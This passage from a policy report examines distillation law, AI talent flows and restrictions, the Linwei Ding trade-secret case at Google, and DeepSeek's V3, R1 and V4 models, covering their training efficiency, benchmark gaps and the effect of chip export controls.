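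Other laws are hard to apply to distillation. Copyright is little help if nobody owns the output. Trade-secret law permits reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret, so a developer's claim could be stronger if the rival used false accounts. A court would still have to decide whether answers that a company sells to millions of people reveal anything secret. Existing export controls don't cover unauthorized distillation at scale, according to Osmonbekov (2026), which is one reason Anthropic has asked the government for help. A bill on the subject is before Congress. Any such law would have to define the offence narrowly enough to spare a customer who trains a small model on answers it has paid for.

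Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. He also thinks a ban would protect two or three frontier labs at the expense of every other developer. He wants Washington to sanction labs that commit fraud on an industrial scale instead, which he believes it already has the legal power to do. Bessent threatened such sanctions in July.

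Sanctions would require the government to show which lab was behind which accounts, and so far it has published its conclusions but not the evidence for them. Sanctions could also hurt American start-ups that have built products on Chinese open models, which they would have to replace if they were barred from dealing with the developers. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the government not to cut off these models, according to Chinese state media. China's Commerce Ministry has promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

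## The case for guarding or attracting talent

A rival needs skilled people to run a distillation campaign, adapt a stolen recipe or get stolen weights working. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence ranked talent first for much the same reason. But "protecting talent" can mean either keeping secrets from people who might carry them to a rival or attracting skilled people and giving them reasons to stay.

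### What people know that documents leave out

Suppose a model's errors suddenly jump during a training run. The cause could be a bad batch of text, a failing chip or a setting that makes the weights change too quickly. An engineer who has seen such jumps before may recognise this one and know whether to go back to an earlier saved copy or wait for the errors to fall again. A team without her has to test each possibility, which costs $48,000 a day on 1,000 chips at $2 an hour each.

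People also know which experiments failed, and labs seldom publish those results. Suppose a team has 20 ideas for improving its training, two of which work, and tests them one at a time in random order. It will need 14 tests on average to find both. If a new colleague has already seen 12 of the bad ideas fail at her previous lab, the team will need only six on average, even if she brings no documents. If each test takes a week on 1,000 chips, avoiding eight tests saves about $2.7 million, nearly the cost of the whole Olmo 3 training run.

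Her judgement about which experiments to try is even harder to write down, and she may not be able to explain it herself. Trade-secret law might give her old employer a claim to the list of 12 failures, but not to her sense of which kinds of ideas tend to fail.

One person rarely has all of this knowledge. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises Congress on China, Lohn (2026) gives the example of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Building one is hard even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience spread across teams of engineers. A rival that hires one of those engineers gets only part of that experience.

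### Where the two policies conflict

Governments protect secrets by refusing visas or requiring a licence before a foreign colleague may see certain technology. Labs vet their staff and limit what each person can see. To attract people, governments offer visas and permanent residence, and labs offer money, chips and interesting work.

Policies to guard talent and policies to attract it conflict when they affect the same person. A Chinese-born researcher has less reason to join a lab that would keep her off its best project, and if the United States refuses her a visa, she may well do her research in China. Permanent residence is one of the best inducements the country can offer, but it ends the deemed-export limits on what she may see.

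If a researcher moves from Beijing to San Francisco, the United States gains a researcher and China loses one, so her move counts twice in a comparison between the two countries. A government deciding whether to admit her has to weigh that benefit against the chance that she later takes a secret home.

Some measures avoid the conflict. For example, granting access by project, as in RAND's compartments, makes everyone's work harder but doesn't single anyone out by nationality.

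Several proposals focus on attracting talent. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), from the last days of the Biden administration, found that demand for AI talent appeared to be growing faster than the supply from American universities. It suggested training more students, attracting more people trained abroad, retaining more of those trained at home, and giving capable workers in other fields incentives to switch. ITIF's *AI Is Powering the US Economy, But Who's Powering AI?* (2025) proposes a special category for foreign AI researchers within the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. ARI would replace sweeping security holds on Chinese scientists with case-by-case vetting.

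### Where leading researchers train and work

Most counts of leading AI researchers are based on who publishes at NeurIPS, one of the field's top conferences, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin. The best-known series is MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, from the Paulson Institute.

| Share of leading researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
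| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |

The Economist later applied the same method to the 2025 conference and found that half of the researchers had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The share who began in the United States had fallen from 20 percent in 2019 to 12 percent.

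American employers depend heavily on AI researchers educated in China. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 38 percent of the top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities.

Counts based on conference papers probably understate American strength in AI talent, especially after 2022. Frontier labs now publish little of their best work, so a researcher who joins one may disappear from the data. Tracking individual researchers over time avoids this problem.

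An earlier CSET study found that 91 percent of Chinese students who earned AI doctorates in the United States were still there five years later. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in the 2019 sample who worked at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With a sample of 100, the true share who stayed could plausibly be from 79 to 92 percent, but even 79 percent is high after six years of visa trouble, pandemic travel bans and political tension.

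The average doesn't show how much one departure can matter. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. He founded Moonshot AI in 2023, and three years later its Kimi K3 model alarmed Washington.

The fall in new arrivals is a bigger worry than departures. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before the latest count, and 11 in the latest.

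The institute's chart shows net flows (arrivals minus departures), so arrivals may have fallen much less than the net figure. For example, if arrivals fell by a fifth, from 1,000 researchers to 800, while departures rose from 500 to 745, the net gain would fall by 89 percent, from 500 to 55. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country.

### Linwei Ding and the Google files

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on clustering, which connects thousands of AI chips so they can train one model together. According to The Wire China's reconstruction from the trial evidence, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*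 puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, uploaded between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023.

Prosecutors identified trade secrets in 105 of the documents. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer. They were therefore algorithmic secrets about how to get more out of compute.

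Ding was also trying to use his experience to find a job in China, mostly without success. The food-delivery company Meituan thought he knew too little about GPU development. Another company worried that Google's systems were so different from everyone else's that a Google engineer might adapt badly elsewhere. A Beijing start-up did hire him, and its chairman asked whether some internal Google material was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were but that "knowledge is not" once a person has left. The law makes roughly the same distinction, but Ding had taken the documents too.

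In 2023, while still on Google's payroll, Ding founded a company in Shanghai. He told investors that fewer than ten people in the world could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips, and that he was one of them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports a prosecutor's argument that Ding stole the files because he wanted more than his own knowledge and experience could get him. The government's experts testified that the files would let him skip huge parts of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could use the files to rebuild even part of the system. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had passed them to anyone.

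In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on August 20 and upheld the rest (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). In his view, the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year in prison, less one day. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and spend two years under supervision after his release (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

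Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, the start-up programme that had invested in it and three related firms. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry, which called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

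The Ding case was mainly a loss of documents. Any Chinese employer could have hired Ding for what he knew, and most of those he approached turned him down. The files made his pitch more convincing, and investors asked for technical details that his own experience did not supply. But a thief who understands the files is more dangerous than one who doesn't, so a rival would have gained more from getting both Ding and his documents than from getting either alone.

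Controls based on nationality would have been a poor defence against Ding. In 2020, well before he began uploading files, he was close to getting his green card, which would have exempted him from the deemed-export rule. Limits on access might have helped more, because over 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents.

Google's monitoring also failed. Its software tracked six million uploads and downloads a day, but Ding copied text in a way that removed the labels that would have set off a warning. In early December 2023 an investigator called Ding about 66 files he had uploaded, had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and closed the case. Ding took the call in China while his intern swiped Ding's badge at the office in California. Google learned the rest about three weeks later, when someone outside the company reported that Ding had given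 a presentation to investors in Beijing.

### Suits over departing staff

American labs lose far more people to one another than to China. Most of these labs are in California, which does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so their main legal protection is trade-secret law.

In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired away xAI employees to get source code and methods for building data centres. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that it described misconduct by former employees without adequately alleging any by OpenAI. To hold a rival liable, a lab therefore has to show more than that its employees took files and then went to work for that rival.

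Criminal cases are rarer. The best-known precedent is the case of Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving project when he left for Uber. Rosenblatt (2020), in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, reports that prosecutors urged a prison term as a deterrent. His sentence was 50% longer than Ding's, although his new employer was American.

### Visas, screening and travel limits

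American visa rules exclude some foreigners and make others more expensive to hire. In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support military-civil fusion, and President Biden kept the suspension. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country, initially for a year. Frontier labs can easily afford this, since American companies have reportedly offered star researchers bonuses of up to $100 million. But it is a large expense for a university hiring a junior researcher, and many people enter the field through universities.

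An employer that petitions for an H-1B worker must state whether it needs a deemed-export licence to share technology with that worker. Most AI research has not required one, because few of the techniques were on the control lists. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed that this can change quickly for a company's foreign staff.

Companies screen people too, but federal law generally forbids them to discriminate by national origin, so they rely on checks and monitoring that apply to everyone. A company's public statements can also drive people away. After Anthropic implied in 2025 that China was an "adversarial nation", the Chinese researcher Yao Shunyu left for a competitor, Google DeepMind, though he stayed in the United States. The Economist's *America is foolishly waving goodbye to thousands of Chinese boffins* quotes him as saying that the statement was about 40 percent of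 his reason for leaving.

China restricts its AI researchers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that Washington might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported soon afterwards that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

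Such limits can keep know-how at home, but they also deter recruits, much as American visa bans do. A Chinese researcher in California considering an offer from Beijing has to ask whether she could leave again. China tries to outweigh such doubts with money. ARI describes state recruitment packages that include signing bonuses of more than $400,000, housing and other benefits.

### The argument over restriction

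The case for restriction starts with tacit knowledge, which is hard to steal from a distance. If a rival can get it only by hiring someone who has it, a government can slow its spread by restricting researchers' movement. Insiders also have legitimate access, so defences against hackers do little to stop them. Lohn says that Beijing has drawn researchers to China both with inducements, such as the Thousand Talents recruitment programme, and with coercion. Even a loyal researcher may come under pressure that her colleagues do not if her family lives in China.

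Yang took home a doctorate and experience of openly published research, neither of which a frontier lab's secrecy rules would have covered. His career therefore supports restriction less than it seems to. The United States might have kept him by giving him better reasons to stay. Refusing to admit him would have left a talented Tsinghua University graduate in Beijing.

Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, argues that closing off educational exchange harms the United States more than China. He points to a "capture effect", by which America has drawn in high-performing students and researchers from China for decades. Restrictions on exchange also do not affect researchers who never leave China. According to the Hoover Institution, over half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers have never had an affiliation outside China.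 Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* argues more broadly that people who stayed in the country are building China's frontier AI.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth V a year to a lab, and the chance that she leaks something important in a given year is p. By a rough calculation, excluding her is worthwhile only if the leak would cost more than V/p. If her work is worth $5 million and the chance is 0.1 percent, the leak would have to cost $5 billion, roughly what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on research and development compute in 2024. At 1 percent, the threshold is $500 million. If she goes to work for a rival instead, the rival's gain raises the threshold. These values are invented, but they suggest that exclusion makes more sense for a lab's few most valuable projects than for a whole company or country.

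Restrictions may also push people towards the rival. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics. Yu Xie and colleagues studied what followed across all the sciences. They found that departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 percent and that two-thirds of those who left went to China, according to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. In their survey of scientists of Chinese descent, 61 percent had considered leaving and 45 percent avoided applying for federal grants.

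Supporters of restriction can reply that a 75 percent rise from a low level is still a small number of people. Xie's team also found that most China-born scientists intended to stay, and 87 of the 100 AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed did. The pandemic and better jobs in China would have drawn some people home anyway. The Economist reports that the share of foreign AI researchers who went to China after an American doctorate rose only from 4 to 8 percent between 2019 and 2022. These replies leave out people who never came, and the recent fall in net arrivals suggests there may be many.

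Departures may also hurt the United States less than they seem to. CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that China can benefit from its scientists while they work abroad, so their return may not even be in its best interest. If that is right, keeping a researcher in California does not keep her ideas out of China, and China gains less than expected when she returns. This weakens the case for spending heavily to keep any one person and, just as much, the case for travel and visa limits.

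Suspicion by nationality also harms the people under suspicion. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Even in Ding's case, where the evidence of theft was strong, Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the charges if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed is not a crime, and that Ding's offence was using technology that did not belong to him. Ding was convicted of theft, which supports their argument, though his acquittal on the espionage counts gives weight to Chhabria's doubts.

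### Talent when AI does more of the research

AI agents now do a growing part of researchers' work, which could make people less or more important. ARI notes that some companies already need fewer engineers for a given set of software tasks, and suggests that this could reduce demand for junior staff and raise the value of rarer talent.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 20 for choosing and interpreting experiments and 80 for coding and monitoring. If agents take over the 80 hours, one researcher can complete five projects in the time one used to take. If she picks successful ideas twice as often as a colleague does, her lead in the number of successful projects becomes five times as large. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the judgement behind its models, so for now good judgement is probably becoming more valuable. The team also needs enough compute to run five projects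 instead of one.

The advantage of having the best researchers disappears once AI agents choose experiments as well as they do. Protecting talent would then largely mean protecting model weights and the chips that run them. A country with few leading researchers but plenty of chips would gain most.

AI agents may make talent easier to steal before they replace it. Lohn points out that companies are writing down their institutional knowledge in digital form so that AI can use it, which lets hackers take more of it. A researcher who explains to an agent why she stopped one experiment and started another leaves a record of judgement that used to exist only in her head. If she and her agents exchange 40,000 words a day, a working year's conversations total about 60 megabytes. A thief could copy them in ten minutes, even over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes per second. A lab that keeps such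 records therefore has to guard them as closely as its code, and a rival that obtains them has less need to hire her.

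## What DeepSeek showed

Hangzhou-based DeepSeek had far fewer chips than the leading American labs, but its V3 and R1 models, released in December 2024 and January 2025, came close to theirs. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on the news, wiping out $600 billion of its value (Zegart and Johnston, 2025, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*). Investors seem to have decided that advanced AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. DeepSeek also published both models' weights and described its methods in detail, so outsiders can compare the case with each of the four positions on what to protect.

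### The $5.6 million training run

V3 has 671 billion weights. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is the Chinese-market version of the H100, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, about twice the cost of the larger Olmo 3 model.

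That figure covers only the official training of V3, and DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. For example, before training V3 with low-precision numbers, the team tried the method on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each. The larger one was similar to V2, the company's previous model, which uses 21 billion weights per token. Training a model of that size once with the new method and once with the old would take about 8 percent as much compute as V3's whole pretraining, by the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. The total also excludes the training of a separate reasoning model, whose examples helped make V3's post-training cheap.

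Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates that the true compute costs were closer to half a billion dollars, about 90 times the published figure. The two figures are compatible, because a company can use the same stock of chips for many experiments and several models. Neither figure gives the cost of developing V3 alone. In 2024, final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute. If the same ratio held for DeepSeek, developing V3 would have used about $56 million of compute. That is a guess, but it is probably fairer to compare with an American lab's budget than either of the other figures.

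### How V3 saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. Many of the network's layers contain many small sub-networks, the "experts". For each token, the model scores the experts and uses only the eight with the highest scores, along with any that are always in use. V3 therefore uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 5.5 percent. Some experts receive too many tokens, which overloads their chips while others stand idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but the penalty can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones after each training step.

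DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight machines, so the chips had to exchange a lot of data. The links between machines carried 50 gigabytes per second, less than a third of the speed within a machine. Moving the data would have taken about as long as the calculations, leaving the chips idle for up to half the time. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and wrote software that let the chips work on one batch of text while data for another was in transit.

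A second technique saves memory when the model runs. As a language model generates text, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it can relate the next token to them. With long texts or many users, these numbers can fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. When DeepSeek introduced this technique in V2, in May 2024, it reported that V2 needed 93.3 percent less memory for these numbers than its previous model. The same chip could hold the numbers for about 15 times as much text.

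DeepSeek also did most of V3's calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. 8-bit numbers cover a limited range, so one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that such a value would affect fewer others. It also regularly moved running totals to a more precise format, because the H800 rounded them too roughly. In DeepSeek's trials, the model's error stayed within 0.25 percent of a 16-bit model's.

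Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips. They warn that the gap reflects several differences at once. Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, about 11 times as many as V3, so mixture of experts alone could account for most of the gap. The comparison also overstates DeepSeek's advantage if other American labs were more efficient than Meta. In their broader comparison, Mertens and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for DeepSeek.

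### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

OpenAI hid most of the reasoning of its o1 model and did not publish the training method. DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), four months after o1 came out. The company must have had a version working earlier, because the post-training of its V3 model in December 2024 already used examples from a model in the R1 series.

The first step was to take V3 as it came out of pretraining and give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics questions with a single number as the answer or programming tasks with tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A correct answer earned a reward, as did putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Training then made the better answers in each group more likely and the worse ones less likely. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

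Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If the model gets all 16 right or all 16 wrong, it learns nothing from the problem, so the problems have to be hard but not too hard. The usual method trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer is going. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that model, which saves a good deal of memory and compute.

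The training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it worked examples of long reasoning at this stage.

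This model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples and did another round of reinforcement learning. It then trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions that its own models had written, and finished with more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek rated R1 as comparable on reasoning tasks to the version of o1 that OpenAI had released in December.

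The researchers concluded that the method needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. They had used it little for software engineering because checking each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at such work.

### V4 and the move towards Huawei

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 and again published the weights. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion per token. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion. Much of the work again went into saving compute. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent as much computation per new token and 10 percent as much attention memory as its predecessor V3.2, released four months earlier. It does this by compressing groups of earlier tokens and, in some layers, consulting only the most relevant groups. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes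 a later model that takes the compression further.

DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which by the same rule of thumb took about 10^25 operations, three times as many as V3. If DeepSeek's training compute had grown fivefold a year, like that of frontier models, it would have grown about 8.5-fold in the 16 months between the two models. The estimate leaves out post-training, for which developers now use more compute than in 2024.

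Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train the new model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, and that DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia's. This narrower account is more likely to be right, because DeepSeek tested one of its main pieces of software on both companies' chips but published only the Nvidia version, and it checked other software against programs written for Nvidia's chips.

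DeepSeek said V4-Pro could cost up to 12 times as much to use as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and that it expected the price to fall sharply once new Huawei systems arrived. V4-Pro uses only 3.8 times as many weights per token as V4-Flash. It also takes up more memory, but the difference in price suggests that DeepSeek was rationing access to V4-Pro.

Since then the company has tied itself more closely to Huawei. According to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei post-trained the 1.6-trillion-weight model in June on a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is often a small part of the work, and took only 0.2 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) notes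 that Chinese chips have done well at running models, but their makers are struggling with training, which is much more complex.

DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that using more Chinese chips for training is a major priority and that he expected Huawei to begin delivering them as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Two people told The Information that DeepSeek is also helping to design Huawei's future chips (*How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips*). In November, a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (summarised in TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*). The training would reportedly use the Ascend 950 and could take place in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek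 V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). On December 1, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips so that other companies could do the same (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*).

### An eight-month gap

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro trailed the best models by three to six months in reasoning. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, evaluated V4-Pro in April 2026 and put the gap at about eight months. CAISI (2026) also called V4-Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

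CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: computer security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method that psychologists developed for school exams, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If θ is a model's ability and δ the difficulty of a task, the model solves the task with probability

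p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. V4-Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

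| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
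| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Computer security challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4-Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. It did much worse on the two tests that CAISI had kept from developers or that were not public. Hidden tests are usually better evidence of general ability, because a developer can tune a model to well-known tests, or the model may have seen their questions in training. But the hidden tests here also covered different skills. V4-Pro was weakest in multi-step programming and security tasks, the kind of work for which DeepSeek had found reinforcement learning slow and expensive in 2025.

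CAISI's figure is open to several objections. Each field counted equally, so abstract reasoning and computer security, with one test each, made up two-fifths of the result. CAISI estimated the security score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test, and CAISI had not yet published a full account of it. CAISI also works for a government that would like to find American models ahead. In its favour, CAISI chose the tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure it was running the model properly.

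The statistical margin of error, 28 points either way, matters less than these choices. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were about 460 points and eight months apart, so 28 points is about two weeks of progress. Trusting the public tests puts the gap at two to six months, while giving more weight to the hidden ones puts it at eight months or more.

CAISI also found that V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above.

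### Did DeepSeek defeat the chip controls?

DeepSeek could have legally bought all 2,048 of the H800s it used for V3, so V3 is not evidence that the company got round a ban. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China until it tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek's 2,048 were about a quarter of one percent of the 790,000 A800s and H800s that Harithas counted in the Chinese supply. V3 shows that the first export controls' limit on connection speed achieved little, because DeepSeek's engineers found ways to keep the chips computing despite the slower connections.

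V3 is a more serious problem for the premise that a model near the frontier needs enormous compute. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold for controlled weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. Pretraining would have taken about five months instead of two on the roughly 760 H100s that the rule of November 2026 still allows in one data centre without a licence. The present controls would therefore delay a model like V3 but not prevent it.

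Later events give more support to the case for the controls. DeepSeek priced V4-Pro above its running cost, and the model did not match the American frontier on tests DeepSeek had not prepared for. If chips had stopped mattering, DeepSeek should have been able to bring the price closer to the running cost and match the frontier on those tests. Its training compute also appears to have grown about a third as fast as expected of a frontier developer. To avoid falling further behind, it would have had to make up a factor of nearly three through better methods, better data or other models' answers.

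The evidence also supports the objection that controls encourage China to make its own chips. DeepSeek probably knows as much as any Chinese company about getting the most out of scarce hardware, and it is now giving that knowledge to Huawei. V5 will be a good test. If DeepSeek pretrains it entirely on Ascend chips in 2027 and the model is no further behind than V4 was, American control over chips will have become much less effective, at least against this company. If V5 arrives late or much weaker, or if DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia for the hardest part of the training, the controls are still working.

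### Leaked or rediscovered?

DeepSeek's main techniques appeared in earlier public work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts in language models from Google's GShard in 2020 to the French model Mixtral and DeepSeek's own paper, both in January 2024, and concludes that V3's design had precedents. DeepSeek had already tried the compressed attention memory in V2, and in 2024 its researchers published the reinforcement learning method they later used at larger scale in R1. Some of V3's engineering dealt with the limits of a chip that American labs had no reason to use, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have taken that engineering from them.

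A leak is harder to rule out for R1, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare its method with o1's. But everyone knew from o1 which direction to pursue, and DeepSeek already had the base model and the learning method, so a few months was enough time to combine them. A leaked hint could have saved some of that time without leaving a trace.

The DeepSeek researchers also disclosed that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. Its pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text on purpose. American agencies later accused the company of deliberate distillation as well.

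On the public evidence, independent discovery explains DeepSeek's method better than theft does, at least for the big, visible ideas. Theft would be a better explanation if no earlier papers had led up to the method, or if other teams could not get the published recipe to work. An unusual detail shared with OpenAI's private code would be stronger evidence of theft. Independent discovery would also look less likely if a key member of the team had left OpenAI shortly before the work began. If American labs have many smaller secrets, these could partly explain why V4 did so much worse on hidden tests than on public ones.

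### What publication did to weights and secrets

By publishing R1, DeepSeek reduced the value of other labs' secrets. OpenAI could have had perfect security and still lost most of the advantage of its reasoning method in January 2025, because any lab could now read about a reasoning method that worked. In Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' terms, a follower's publication can end an insight's shelf life for everyone at once. American labs could also learn from DeepSeek's savings, so publication reduced any efficiency lead DeepSeek had.

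DeepSeek's free release of R1 in January 2025 also meant that a thief who wanted a model that could reason well had little to gain from stealing o1's weights. DeepSeek released six smaller models too, made by training Alibaba's and Meta's open models on R1's answers. By CAISI's estimate, someone who stole GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would still have been about eight months ahead of someone who downloaded V4-Pro. DeepSeek's figures suggest a lead of perhaps only two to six months. The gap between the two models was especially large in computer security, where stolen weights might do the most harm.

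V4-Pro also shows how a shortage of chips limits the use of a model's weights. DeepSeek had full access to the model but still could not serve it at a low price to everyone who wanted it.

Publishing may have hurt other Chinese developers more than it hurt American ones. Fortune reported that on the day of V4's release, shares in MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, fell by more than 9 percent, while shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, rose by 10 percent. One day's trading is weak evidence, but a free model most threatens companies whose paid products are only slightly better.

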